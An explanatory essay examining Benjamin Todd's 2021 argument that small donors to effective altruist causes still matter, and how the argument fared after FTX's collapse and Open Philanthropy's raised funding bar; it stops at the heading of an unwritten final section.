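# Benjamin Todd's 2021 argument that small donors still matter, and how it fared after FTX

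## The 2021 funding boom and the question Todd answered

In November 2021 Benjamin Todd argued that people of ordinary means could still do a great deal of good by donating to the causes effective altruists favour, even though very rich supporters had already committed about $50 billion to them. Todd had co-founded 80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people on how to do good with their careers. He made the case in an Effective Altruism Forum post titled *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* (2021). He had come across several people who doubted that their donations would do any good, because large donors seemed to be taking all the opportunities. He had rounded the $50 billion up from an estimate he published in July, so he was partly correcting an impression his own work had given.

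In this debate, a small donor is someone whose gifts are tiny compared with those of the main foundations. That includes a student giving $100, and some of Todd's advice applies to people giving as much as $2 million a year.

### The movement and its two big fortunes

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar or per hour. Its members give to global health and animal welfare, among other causes, and to work to improve the long-run future, chiefly by reducing the risks from AI and pandemics. Grants for this long-run work are called longtermist funding. Members also fund efforts to grow the movement itself, which they call "meta" work.

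Most of the money in 2021 came from very few people. Dustin Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana, and his wife Cari Tuna gave through their foundation, Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, advised the foundation on where to give. In October 2021 Todd gave a talk at an EA conference in London, which his charity, 80,000 Hours, published as *The growth of effective altruism*. He said Moskovitz and Tuna wanted to give away their whole fortune before they died, and would need to reach something like $1 billion a year fairly soon to do so.

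The other fortune belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues at FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Bankman-Fried had met the founders of 80,000 Hours in 2012, when the philosopher William MacAskill spoke to a student group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. MacAskill argued for earning to give, which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income, and Bankman-Fried went on to do so. By the time of Todd's talk, Forbes estimated his net worth at more than $20 billion.

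FTX collapsed in November 2022. Bankman-Fried had moved customers' money to Alameda, a trading firm he controlled, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for fraud and conspiracy in June 2026, according to ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026). The fraud was not public in 2021, when Todd counted the FTX founders as the movement's second-largest source of money.

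### The July estimate

In *Is effective altruism growing?*, which 80,000 Hours published in July 2021, Todd added up the funds committed to EA causes. The total was $46.1 billion. He counted money that he expected donors to give over time, most of which they had not yet given.

| Source | Billions of dollars | How Todd reached the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's estimated $25 billion |
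| FTX team | 16.5 | Forbes's estimates of Bankman-Fried's wealth after a July funding round, with some co-founders who also meant to give |
| Donors who follow the charity evaluator GiveWell (without Good Ventures) | 3.3 | $100 million a year, discounted at 4% |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | A guess, possibly far too low |
| Founders Pledge, whose members are entrepreneurs | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion pledged |
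| Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income | 0.5 | $2.3 billion pledged, less 80% for people who drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | A guess |

Good Ventures and FTX together account for $39 billion, or about 85% of the total, and FTX alone accounts for about 36%. Everyone else, from the crypto investors to thousands of people who had pledged a share of their salaries, accounts for about $7 billion.

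The individual entries are rough. For example, a steady $100 million a year, discounted at 4%, is worth $2.5 billion. To get Todd's $3.3 billion, the giving has to grow by about 1% a year, or the discount rate has to be 3%. This difference is small compared with the uncertainty in the large entries. Todd wrote that he had estimated most of the figures off the top of his head, that the total could easily be off by $10 billion, and that the value of FTX could fall steeply, as it later did. In the October talk he was more cautious and allowed for an error of a factor of five in either direction. Taken literally, that would put the total between about $9 billion and $230 billion.

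Todd also guessed that committed funds were about $10 billion in 2015, which implies a 4.6-fold increase, or about 37% a year. He thought most of the growth had come in the previous year or two, with the boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies. FTX did not exist in 2015, so its founders account for $16.5 billion of the $36 billion increase, nearly half.

Actual giving was far smaller, at about $420 million a year according to Todd's figure from early 2020. Roughly 60% of it went through Open Philanthropy, 20% went through GiveWell and 20% came from everyone else. He guessed that the 2015 figure had been $160 million, so giving had grown by about 21% a year, while the stock of money behind it grew much faster. Donors were giving away only about 1% of that stock each year. In a poll at a 2020 meeting, EA leaders' median answer for the right percentage was 3%, which would have meant about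 $1.4 billion on the July total.

Todd attributed the gap partly to Open Philanthropy, which had deliberately held its grants at $200 million to $300 million a year since 2017 while it reviewed its results and hired staff. The FTX founders also had no foundation yet, their wealth was hard to turn into cash, and they were giving only millions. So more than a third of the money in the total belonged to people who had barely started to donate, and a small organisation looking for funds in the summer of 2021 had no ordinary way to apply to them.

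### The overhang sum

Todd was most interested in the balance between money and people. He had argued since 2015 that the movement had a funding overhang, meaning more money than the available people and projects could use well. He soon came to regret the phrase. The July article contains a short calculation of how large the overhang might be, using numbers he called "semi-made-up".

He started with what it would cost to employ the movement's members. If there were 2,500 of them in 2015, EA donors paid the salaries of 30%, and each of these 750 people cost $100,000 a year, the annual wage bill would be $75 million. Todd assumed that donors could withdraw 2% of their capital every year without running it down, so $10 billion would yield $200 million a year, leaving $125 million after wages.

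For 2021, Todd used 7,500 people and $50 billion. The same 30% is now 2,250 people, who cost $225 million a year, while the capital yields $1 billion. That leaves a surplus of $775 million a year, about six times what it was in 2015. The surplus grew because membership had tripled while the money, which already more than covered the costs in 2015, had grown fivefold.

A surplus appears even if the three assumptions are somewhat off. Each employee would have to cost over $440,000 a year before the 2021 surplus fell to zero, and Todd noted that 2% could be a very conservative rate of withdrawal. If donors meant to spend their capital within 30 years, roughly the length of a member's career, they could withdraw 3% or 4% a year. At 4%, the surplus rises to $1,775 million. Todd also estimated the total value of members' labour. He valued each member's labour at $50,000 to $500,000 a year and assumed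 20 working years remaining. For some 7,400 active members, this gave a total of $7.4 billion to $74 billion, with a central guess of about $20 billion, less than half of donors' capital. He pointed out that in most economies, people's skills are thought to be worth more than the physical capital.

The calculation's weak point is that it counts only salaries for EA members, but EA donors also pay for a great deal else, such as malaria nets, cash for very poor households, and university research by scientists who have never heard of the movement. Todd acknowledged this. He wrote that the surplus would not go to waste, since donors could invest it or hire outsiders, but that some especially good projects would be lost because only people with an EA outlook were likely to carry them out. The calculation also pools every cause, whereas Todd located the overhang mainly in longtermist and meta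 work and was much less sure that global health had one.

Todd's arithmetic also can't tell a reader the marginal cost-effectiveness of giving, which is the good done by the next dollar rather than the average dollar, and is what a donor most needs to know. Two movements could each have $775 million a year more than their wage bill. If one had a long list of unfunded projects almost as good as those it already supports, and the other had run out of ideas for projects, an extra $1,000 would do a lot in the first and next to nothing in the second, but Todd's arithmetic would give the same result for both.

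### What Todd told people to do with their careers

Todd concluded from the overhang that people who could put money to use had become more valuable, because money was plentiful and they were not. He named researchers who could think of new ways to spend large sums, founders and managers who could run big projects, and grantmakers who could judge proposals. He wrote that one more good grantmaker or founder could easily unlock millions of dollars that would otherwise stay invested.

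He estimated that a new donor would usually have to give more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million, to be worth as much as one well-suited person in such a role. For the junior and supporting jobs around those roles, such as research assistants and operations staff, his estimate was $400,000 to $4 million a year. These figures were his intuitions about trade-offs, and he gave them wide error bars. Still, very few people who earn to give can donate $3 million a year, so he advised people at the start of their careers to look very seriously at other options first, and those already earning to give to consider switching.

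In the 80,000 Hours article, Todd counted about 40 supporting roles advertised over two months, or perhaps 240 a year, compared with about 1,000 early-career members looking for this kind of work. So for many of them, earning to give would remain the realistic choice.

Todd called FTX's success "arguably a huge vindication" of earning to give, since a member of the movement had followed the strategy and made billions. But because those billions were now available, the next person to follow it would add less.

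Todd's "by comparison" meant that earning to give had slipped relative to the alternatives, though it could still do a great deal of good. In the 80,000 Hours talk, he said he would not be surprised if earning to give and donating to a charity that simply gives cash to poor people did more good than 98% of jobs.

### How the message went wrong

Many people heard a blunter message, that the movement was rich and so their donations were pointless. Giving What We Can addressed this worry in a February 2022 article. It said it was understandable that people who had seen the $46 billion figure would question the value of earning to give, when small donors were adding "a fraction of a fraction" of what the large ones had yet to hand out. It answered that giving might well have become less valuable relative to certain careers, but not because the movement had all the funding it needed.

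The belief may have hurt small organisations. In the comments on Todd's November post, someone from a small organisation complained that the "EA has loads of money" meme had led people to assume that everything within the movement was fully funded. This made fundraising harder, the commenter said, because prospective donors thought that nobody needed them. The commenter added that the meme did not harm the organisations that really were fully funded, which were more or less only those that Open Philanthropy supported. This is one fundraiser's account, without figures, and it does not establish how much money small organisations lost. But the mechanism is believable, because a group that Open Philanthropy had passed over could be short of money however large the movement's total funding grew.

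Another commenter thought people were really asking whether other members would respect a newcomer who focused on donating. In the movement's early days, this person wrote, the answer was yes, but over time it had become "not really, they'll tell you to do direct work". An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that donors deserved respect and that anyone who made them feel lower in status should stop.

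Todd's post did not reassure others, because they wanted to know where most of the movement's impact would come from, and the answer was clearly large donors. One reader calculated that it would take about 70,000 people on average earnings, each giving 10% of their income, to match the $24 billion then associated with Bankman-Fried. Todd granted that a $100 million gift does far more than a $1,000 gift to the same cause. But he thought the comparison was of little use to someone deciding what to do with $1,000, who should ask how best to use the money they have.

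Todd answered that person with three claims. First, the total amount of money available matters less than the good done by the next dollar, which had probably declined as funding grew but was still high. Second, small donors can be roughly as cost-effective as large ones, because a gift to a project that a foundation also supports will either enlarge the project or free some of the foundation's money for another, an effect known as "funging". Third, small donors can sometimes do better than the foundations if they look for gifts that large grantmakers overlook or cannot make.

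## A $1,000 gift beside a large foundation's grant

Todd's claim that small donors can roughly match large ones rests on an example from AI research. Open Philanthropy had given $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a group at the University of California, Berkeley, that studies the risks from advanced AI. According to Good Ventures' *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, the grant dates from January 2021 and covers five years, which comes to more than $2 million a year. A $1,000 gift is less than a two-thousandth of that yearly amount.

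In *Despite billions of extra funding*, Todd described two possible effects of a $1,000 gift to CHAI. CHAI might end up with $1,000 more than it would otherwise have had. In that case, the gift does about as much good as the last $1,000 of Open Philanthropy's own grant, because it pays for whatever CHAI would have bought next. Or Open Philanthropy might give CHAI $1,000 less in its next funding round, which leaves CHAI no better off but frees $1,000 for other grants from Open Philanthropy's longtermist budget. Todd expected some mixture of the two. The donor doesn't need to know the proportions, since either way another $1,000 goes to work that Open Philanthropy considers only just worth funding.

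In a 2019 chapter on what they call the "hidden zero problem", Budolfson and Spears calculate the effect of a donation by multiplying three factors: the good done per unit of the charity's activity, the activity per dollar of its budget, and the change in its budget per dollar donated. If the last factor is zero, the gift achieves nothing through that charity, however good the charity is. When a $1,000 gift to CHAI leads Open Philanthropy to cut its own grant by the same amount, the last factor is zero, and Todd's argument depends entirely on what Open Philanthropy does with the money it saves.

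Some of Todd's readers suggested that a gift from another donor might lead Open Philanthropy to give more, because it preferred not to supply most of an organisation's budget. Todd thought it would usually add less than a dollar for each dollar donated, because by then it often paid 66% of a budget and sometimes all of it.

### The donor lottery

Todd also cited an argument by Carl Shulman, who worked for the Future of Humanity Institute and consulted for Open Philanthropy. In *If big donors have much better opportunities than small donors*, Shulman (2014) considered the possibility that large donors achieve more per dollar, perhaps because they can afford to research their grants. He proposed that a small donor could in that case swap a donation for a 1/n chance of making one n times as large, less some costs and tax.

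He developed the idea in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, written in late 2016, when other effective altruists were setting up such a lottery. Someone with $1,000 buys a 1-in-100 chance of deciding where $100,000 goes. The expected donation is still $1,000, but only the winner has to research where to give, and $100,000 may justify taking time off work to do it. The argument is for risk-neutral donors, who care about the expected amount of good and don't mind that they will probably lose.

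Shulman also described a simpler way for a donor to do as well as a foundation. The donor can give to something the foundation already supports, then email the foundation to ask it to cut its grant by the same amount. He treated this as a minimum and thought lottery winners could often do better, since he put the best size for a donor somewhere between $100,000 and $100 million. Above that, extra money can do less good. If the best project needs only a few hundred thousand dollars, a 10% chance of $1 million is worth less than a guaranteed $100,000.

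The lottery addresses the disadvantage of being a small donor, but it isn't evidence that donations of any size do much good. If Open Philanthropy's last dollar achieved almost nothing, a small donor who was just as effective per dollar would also achieve almost nothing.

### How good was the last dollar?

Todd's best evidence came from global health, where GiveWell compares programmes with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to very poor households. In a technical post of November 2021, Open Philanthropy wrote that GiveWell's weakest grants in recent years had been about 10 times as cost-effective as cash, and that it expected this to settle at around 7 to 8 times. Todd took the lower number and called the 30% fall modest. He wrote that at 8 times cash, $4,250 does as much good as saving the life of a child under five. Open Philanthropy estimated that actually saving a child's life at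 that level would cost $6,000 to $7,000, ignoring other benefits.

The fall was modest partly because programmes such as bednet distribution can grow a lot before they become much less effective. Open Philanthropy assumed that doubling the money for GiveWell's recommendations would lower the return on the next dollar by about 23%. It expected returns to research and advocacy, which depend more on people, to be closer to logarithmic, where doubling the money halves the return on the next dollar. CHAI's work falls into this second group, so the global health figures probably make the outlook for a gift to CHAI seem better than it was.

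The drop from 10 to 7 is also within the margin of error, because Open Philanthropy was not confident that its bar was within a factor of two of the right value. Todd's conclusion can hold despite an error of that size. In his worst case, donors would run out of better options and give billions as cash. He thought this would still produce about 100 times as much wellbeing as spending the money on themselves, because a dollar matters about 100 times as much to someone with a hundredth of the income.

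GiveWell's *Expanding Our Search for Cost-Effective Ways to Reduce Poverty* explains that the organisation now considers GiveDirectly's cash programme about three times as cost-effective as it did before, partly because infant deaths fell in households that received $1,000. This improves Todd's worst case. It also means that what counted as "7 times cash" in 2021 would be only a little over twice cash on the newer estimate, although the bednets did no less good.

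Todd had no such number for longtermist work, including CHAI's field, so he relied on his own opinion of recent grants by the Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations and makes mostly small longtermist grants. He thought even the worst looked "pretty good". He had the impression that the bar had dropped a little, since funders were now paying for things like PhD programmes.

### What happens to the money a foundation saves

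The day after Todd's post, a pseudonymous blogger replied on the same forum, arguing that Todd's reasoning about funging was flawed. The blogger pointed out that whether a gift frees useful money depends on how Open Philanthropy decides what to spend, and considered three possibilities.

| How Open Philanthropy decides | What happens to the $1,000 it saves on CHAI |
|---|---|
| Fixed budget: it funds the best projects it can find, up to a set amount each year | It goes to the next-best project |
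| Fixed bar: it funds everything above a set level of cost-effectiveness | It stays in the bank, because every project above the bar already has its money |
| Limited staff time: it funds every very good project that its staff manage to assess | It stays in the bank, because the foundation is short of staff time, not money |

Todd is right if the budget is fixed. The blogger doubted that it was, because donors were giving away only about 1% of their capital each year, and thought limited staff time was the most plausible explanation for the low spending. A lack of researchers could explain why a foundation had overlooked a good charity, but not why it wouldn't give more to one it already knew well. A small donor might therefore do some good by backing a project that Open Philanthropy had missed, but would achieve very little by adding to one of its existing grants, as in the CHAI example.

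Todd replied that a bar was the closest description, but the bar moves. Most large donors intend to give away a certain share of their wealth unless the opportunities become very poor. They set the bar at the level that will let them do so over the years. If more money arrives, they lower the bar and fund projects they would otherwise have turned down, though this may take several years. In effect, Todd was saying that Open Philanthropy does have a fixed budget, which covers decades rather than a single year.

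He illustrated this with invented numbers. Suppose the first $1 billion spent on longtermist work produces 1,000 units of good per dollar, the next $10 billion produces 100 per dollar, and the next $100 billion produces 10. Donors with $10 billion can pay for the whole first tranche and $9 billion of the second:

(1 × 1,000 + 9 × 100) ÷ 10 = 190 units per dollar

If small donors now add $1 million between them, it also goes into the second tranche and earns 100 per dollar. That is well below the average of 190, but it equals what the large donors got for their own last million. A second $10 billion does worse, because only $1 billion of it fits in the second tranche and the rest has to go into the third:

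(1 × 100 + 9 × 10) ÷ 10 = 19 units per dollar

Each tranche is ten times the size of the one before and a tenth as productive, so all three yield the same total, roughly as they would with logarithmic returns. Todd noted that the real curve would be smooth. His sharp steps exaggerate how much a new billionaire lowers the return on further donations. In the example, doubling the money cuts the return on the next dollar from 100 to 10. On a smooth logarithmic curve that also returned 100 per dollar at $10 billion, it would fall only to 50, and the second $10 billion would average about 69. The model illustrates how extra money can be less valuable than before and still well worth giving, but Todd made up the numbers, so they don't measure how valuable the money really was.

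*2021 Allocation to GiveWell Top Charities* (Berger, 2021), published four days before Todd's post, provides better evidence of how Open Philanthropy behaved. Open Philanthropy had previously wanted, in principle, to fund everything GiveWell found above its bar. Now it would plan amounts in advance, $300 million for 2021 and tentatively $500 million in each of the next two years, and let the bar vary more than the spending. It would not change the $500 million because of modest changes in what GiveWell raised from others. Over the long run, other people's gifts could still affect its plans, so Berger said that any resulting reduction in its own giving would be limited but "not necessarily to zero".

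This favours Todd over the blogger. A gift to GiveWell in late 2021 mostly added to the total, although Berger warned that GiveWell would probably not spend the extra until a later year. Later practice also fits Todd's description. GiveWell (2026) sets its threshold at a level where it expects to be able to fund everything above it, and Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) halves the foundation's global health bar, mainly because the foundation expects more money in the future. But all of this concerns global health. Berger made no similar promise about AI research, so if someone else gave CHAI $1,000, Open Philanthropy could still reduce its own grant.

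### Whether the money can wait

If the foundation keeps the difference and spends it well later, no harm is done. When a reader pointed this out, the blogger called it a good point but said it depended on how confident one was that Moskovitz would give his money away. Foundations can also change their values over time.

The blogger had asked why Open Philanthropy didn't fund CEPI, a $3.5 billion programme to develop vaccines against future pandemics, if it was as worthwhile as Todd suggested. Todd answered that Open Philanthropy expected to find opportunities 10 to 100 times as cost-effective in the coming years. Another commenter found this highly implausible, arguing that if someone was going to build human-level AI in 2060, there was limited time to influence the outcome, and AI safety would not become ten times easier to work on in a few years. The commenter added that private spending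 on AI research had been growing by 27% a year.

The objection is strongest for Todd's own example, AI safety. A foundation that saves $1,000 for malaria can still find children to protect in 20 years, but $1,000 saved for AI safety does nothing for that cause if the decisive period passes first. Todd partly agreed. He thought donors should be spending perhaps 5% of their capital a year rather than 1%, and he expected Open Philanthropy's grants to grow several-fold within a decade. Coefficient Giving has since moved toward the commenter's view. It cites the rapid advance of AI as its reason for quickly expanding its work on AI risks, and as a secondary reason for spending its global health money sooner.

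### Hiring a hundredth of a researcher

A commenter on Todd's post questioned the value of the other outcome, in which CHAI really does have $1,000 more to spend. The commenter asked what a research organisation would do with a little extra money if it had already hired everyone it thought worth hiring. It can't employ a small fraction of a person, and the next candidate may be much weaker than the last. The commenter expected the value of extra money to drop sharply beyond that point if nearly all the organisation's costs are salaries.

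Todd replied that there are "no sharp cut offs". He argued that an organisation can nearly always find a use for 1% more money, and that even if one can't, returns across the whole community are smooth. Effective altruists were giving about $400 million a year, and another $1,000 would do about as much good as the last $1,000 of that. The commenter agreed about global health but not about research.

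Côté and Steuwer (2022), in *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism*, help to separate what is right in Todd's reply from what isn't. They criticise what they call "myopic marginalism", the habit of assuming that the next dollar will achieve about as much as the last one. This works for bednets but fails where benefits come in lumps. In their example, a farmer needs to move a rock that takes two people to lift. The first worker achieves nothing alone, so a farmer who judged by that worker would never hire anyone. The second worker then appears to achieve everything, though both are necessary.

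They allow that some lumps are easy to handle. A water treatment plant provides nothing until someone has paid its fixed costs, but engineers know roughly what those are and can include them in the calculation. Hiring is similar. If a researcher costs $100,000 a year and a donor has no idea how much of that CHAI has already raised, a $1,000 gift has about a 1-in-100 chance of completing the salary. Shulman's lottery produces the same odds deliberately. On average, the gift pays for a hundredth of a researcher, so having to hire whole people is not a serious problem for Todd's argument.

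The commenter's other point, that the next candidate may be much worse, is more serious, and looking at the whole community instead of one group doesn't necessarily solve it. If CHAI has run out of good candidates while ten other groups still have some, money can move to those groups, and Todd is right. If the whole field has hired nearly everyone suited to the work, the value of extra donations falls steeply at all the groups at about the same time, and so across the community too. Deciding which was true of AI safety requires evidence about the supply of researchers, not just a general argument about margins.

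Côté and Steuwer are most concerned with cases where nobody knows how large the lump is. Footbinding in China lasted a thousand years and then ended within a generation, once a large enough minority of families had given it up. A campaign against such a custom may seem useless until it reaches the tipping point, and campaigners can't tell beforehand where that is. Past results are then a poor guide to what the next dollar will do. Côté and Steuwer wrote about aid charities, but their reasoning would apply to AI safety if most of its value came from a few breakthroughs or a single change in policy. Todd's estimate could then be too low as easily as too high, because the next dollar might be the one that reaches the tipping point. Côté and Steuwer think it reasonable to support either charities with measurable results or charities without them.

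### Good per dollar and share of the total

One of Todd's critics accepted that a small donor could achieve about as much per dollar as a professional grantmaker, but was still not persuaded that small donors mattered. Together they had about a tenth as much money as Good Ventures and FTX combined, so they would have to be ten times as cost-effective to do as much good in total.

That is correct, and it doesn't contradict Todd. In his invented example, the small donors' $1 million does 100 units of good per dollar, the same as the large donors' last million, but accounts for only about one part in 19,000 of all the good done. That share matters to someone deciding whether the movement should spend time recruiting thousands of ordinary donors or looking for another billionaire, but not to someone choosing where to give $1,000.

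A reader of Shulman's post pointed out that people also confuse matching a large donor today with matching what small donors could achieve in the past. A small donor may do as much good per dollar as Open Philanthropy, while both do less than a small donor could have done a few years earlier, before the foundation took the best opportunities. This changes little for people who give a fixed amount every year, because they only need to find the best use for it. It matters more to people who weigh each gift against other things they could buy, since they might reasonably give less if a dollar now achieves less. Shulman replied that the advantage of getting to a cause early had "declined some, but not collapsed".

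## The collapse of FTX and the higher funding bar

The money behind effective altruism was shrinking before FTX failed. Technology shares and cryptocurrencies fell in the first half of 2022, and by the summer people were asking where the funding overhang had gone. In July, Todd replied on the EA Forum and asked them to stop using the phrase, which he had helped to spread. "Overhang" suggests that there is a correct amount of money and that any more is surplus. In Todd's view, more money always helps, though each addition helps less than the one before.

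Todd preferred to talk about the funding bar. As he had told the pseudonymous blogger in 2021, the bar falls when more money arrives. It rises when money is lost or people discover more good projects. He gave rough figures for how it had moved.

| Date | Global health (multiples of cash transfers) | Longtermist work (arbitrary units) |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 10 | 10 |
| 2021 | 7 | 2 |
| Summer 2022 | 8 | 3 |

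The global health column follows GiveWell's estimates. The longtermist column is Todd's guess, in units he made up, so only the changes within that column are meaningful.

Those changes are hard to reconcile with what he had written eight months earlier. In *Despite billions of extra funding*, he said the longtermist bar had come down "a little bit" compared with a few years before, but a fall from 10 to 2 is 80%. The two comparisons start at different dates, and some of the drop may have come soon after 2015. But in July 2022 Todd attributed it to the boom in technology shares and cryptocurrencies, which he had mostly dated to 2020 and 2021. If his later guess was more accurate, he understated the drop in 2021.

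It also affects his advice on where to give. In 2021 he expected a donation to the Long-Term Future Fund to be perhaps 10 to 100 times as cost-effective as one to a global health fund, in line with a 2018 survey of EA leaders. If the longtermist bar fell to a fifth of its old level after that survey, while GiveWell's fell to seven tenths, the range would shrink to roughly 3 to 29 times. Someone who accepted Todd's other assumptions would still have chosen the Long-Term Future Fund.

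Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher in the movement, defended the old term that same month in *What I mean by “funding overhang”* (2022). He described a flow of people available to do projects and a flow of money available to fund them. Many academic fields have too many people for the available money, so an extra dollar easily employs someone, while an extra applicant mostly displaces another. Longtermist work had too few people, so an extra dollar did little to increase the number employed, and most new money went unspent.

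This didn't make donations useless, because the unspent money stayed in what he called the war chest. He expected the overhang to end at some point, and the savings to become important then. A donor who gave to a project that a foundation would have funded anyway was in effect adding to the foundation's savings. Cotton-Barratt and Todd therefore agreed that small gifts still helped. But Cotton-Barratt's version makes it clearer that much of the benefit lay in the future, and depended on money becoming scarce again while the savings were still there. Money became scarce four months later, when FTX collapsed and the savings in one of the two main war chests turned out not to exist.

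### The end of the Future Fund

Bankman-Fried and three colleagues had set up a longtermist grantmaker, the FTX Future Fund, that year. When it launched on 28 February, it planned to distribute at least $100 million in 2022 and said it could in principle distribute $1 billion (FTX Future Fund, 2022). It received about 1,700 applications in its first open round and funded 69 of them. By June it had made 262 grants and investments worth $132 million, a figure that the American Bankruptcy Institute also gives. The total had reached $160 million by 1 September (Fortune, 2022), which was above the planned minimum but far below $1 billion.

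Nearly half of the June grants (119) were for less than $50,000. Together they came to about $2 million, while the 41 grants of $500,000 or more came to $109 million. Most of the small grants were made through "regrantors", more than 100 people whom the fund had given their own budgets because they might know of projects that its staff didn't. Todd had told small donors that they could sometimes do better than the foundations by finding small grants like these. For much of 2022, until FTX collapsed in November, a billionaire's fund was competing with them for those grants.

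According to Fortune, the fund's staff resigned on 10 November, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy. In their public letter, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues (2022) wrote that they could no longer process grants and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grant commitments.

The $160 million was the amount awarded, and some grants were payable in instalments. Press reports that autumn said $90 million had been given through the fund. If that was the total paid out, recipients never received about $70 million of the awards. One forum reader guessed that the unpaid amount was $90 million, but reached that figure partly by adding about $30 million of regrants to the $160 million. The fund's June total had already included regrants.

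The losses spread beyond the movement's own organisations. The American Bankruptcy Institute found that at least 20 researchers at leading universities had received more than $100,000 each, and university projects accounted for over $13 million. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, had a grant from a separate Bankman-Fried charity, Building a Stronger Future. Fortune reported that the grant payments for April 2023 and April 2024 were on hold. Grantees who already had their money worried that they might have to return it, because those in charge of a bankruptcy can try to recover earlier payments to repay creditors.

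A comment under the resignation letter shows how funging had worked with two large funders. Someone at Lightcone, which had accepted a Future Fund grant, explained that Lightcone had preferred Bankman-Fried's money partly because taking it left Open Philanthropy with more to spend on others. That reasoning was sound while FTX was paying. Once FTX stopped, the effect reversed, and its former grantees had to compete with Open Philanthropy's existing applicants for funding.

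### Open Philanthropy raises its bar

Open Philanthropy held no investments in FTX, but its co-chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, wrote on 10 November that it would have to fund a smaller share of longtermist projects. It now had to consider FTX's grantees as well as its own. Its capital had also fallen, partly because the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had dropped, and the number of people doing longtermist work was still growing. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments until it had worked out a new funding bar, but it honoured existing ones and continued to make some urgent grants.

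The pause lasted until about the end of December. Karnofsky described its replacement in *We’re no longer “pausing most new longtermist funding commitments”* (2023). His staff ranked nearly all the longtermist grants Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by FTX's funders, and divided the list into tiers. They then calculated how much they could spend each year if the capital had to last 20 to 50 years. With a real return of 5%, spending about 8% of the initial capital annually would exhaust it in 20 years, and spending 5.5% would do so in 50. They assumed that longtermist work would receive 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's money.

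They settled on funding everything in the top four tiers and some projects in the fifth, such as those that took little time to investigate. About 40% of the past 18 months' spending would have fallen in the top four tiers, and about 70% in the top five. Karnofsky suggested 55% as a reasonable single figure for what would pass, leaving 45% that would fail. He called the exercise "very messy" and said that the rejected 45% had not been bad grants. He still expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many more good projects lacked funding.

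Karnofsky's account helps settle the dispute between Todd and the blogger about what a foundation does with money it saves, because it closely matches Todd's description of a bar set to fit a long-term budget. Karnofsky wrote that, in theory, a foundation should compare each grant's value per dollar with that of the worst grant it will ever make, but attempts to calculate this had not produced recommendations he trusted enough to follow. So he chose a sustainable rate of spending first, then set the bar to fit it. Under this system, $1,000 saved on one grant could pay for something lower on the list, although the extra conditions on the fifth tier show that staff time mattered too.

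A small donor might have wanted to fund the projects that had just missed the new bar, but Karnofsky published no list of them. Forum readers asked for one, partly so that other donors could fund those projects, and a few organisations volunteered to have their own tiers published. Others warned that readers would take a judgement on one grant as a judgement on the whole organisation, and that asking every grantee for consent would take a lot of senior staff time.

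### How a threefold loss became a twofold rise

Todd published his own reassessment in March 2023. He estimated that available capital had fallen about threefold, and that the funding bar and the value of extra money had both roughly doubled since the previous summer. He also wrote that about 45% of recent longtermist grants would not clear Open Philanthropy's new bar. This is Karnofsky's central figure for the share of grant dollars, not the number of grants, and Todd omitted its range of 30% to 60%.

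FTX made up only a little over a third of Todd's 2021 total, so its collapse alone can't explain a two-thirds fall. For the total to fall that far, the remaining donors would also have had to lose about $14 billion of their $29.6 billion, nearly half.

Most of that would have to be Moskovitz's, and estimates of his wealth differed widely. In November 2022, a forum commenter used Forbes's figure of $5.8 billion to calculate that the movement's funds had fallen by about 70%, or slightly more than threefold. Todd thought the Forbes figure was too low. Nuño Sempere's *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (2022) records Moskovitz's reply that Bloomberg's estimate of $11.3 billion was about right, except that it left out some $3 billion already in his foundation. With those two amounts added together, the commenter's estimate of the loss fell to 55%, a little over twofold.

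Todd's "threefold" may start from a higher point than his July 2021 total, since Bankman-Fried's estimated wealth rose by several billion dollars after that. Todd gave no starting date, so the figure is rough. The effect on grants is also less direct than it may appear. Sempere plotted Moskovitz's fortune against Open Philanthropy's spending and found little correlation.

Todd explained in one line why the value of money had only doubled when capital had fallen threefold: donors also have to count future donations. He did not show a calculation, but an invented example can illustrate the idea. With logarithmic returns, the value of the next dollar is inversely proportional to the total that donors will eventually spend. Suppose they have $45 billion and expect another $15 billion from people who have not yet joined. If the $45 billion falls to $15 billion and the expected gifts stay the same,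 the total goes from

45 + 15 = 60 to 15 + 15 = 30 billion dollars

The total halves, so the next dollar does twice as much good. Without the future gifts, it would do three times as much.

The $15 billion fits Todd's earlier expectations. In the July 2021 80,000 Hours article, he thought it more likely than not that another donor worth about $20 billion would arrive within a few years, and a 75% chance of that has an expected value of $15 billion. But the example assumes that the scandal deterred no donors, and Todd expected effective altruism to have a controversial reputation for some time. If expected gifts had dropped to $5 billion, the total would have fallen to $20 billion and the value of a dollar would have tripled after all.

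On the same logarithmic curve, donors who double their bar will fund half as much from a given list of projects. Karnofsky's staff cut 45% from their list, which is a rough check on the doubling. Both estimates are too imprecise to expect such a close match, but they at least point to a change of similar size.

Doubling Todd's 3 units for the summer of 2022 gives 6 for early 2023. Taken literally, these figures mean that a longtermist donation in early 2023 did three times as much good as in 2021, but still less than in 2015. The next dollar was worth more because so many good projects had lost their funding, so the increase was good news only for people deciding whether to give. It was also unclear whether the increase was large enough to affect career choices. Todd had written in July 2022 that the uncertainties in effective altruism were so large that a twofold change in the funding bar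 would alter few decisions. A forum commenter who had also estimated in November that extra money was worth about twice as much took a similar view. The commenter guessed that the income above which earning to give made sense was closer to $500,000 than $100,000, and doubted that many people were close enough to that threshold to switch.

### Small donors as insurance

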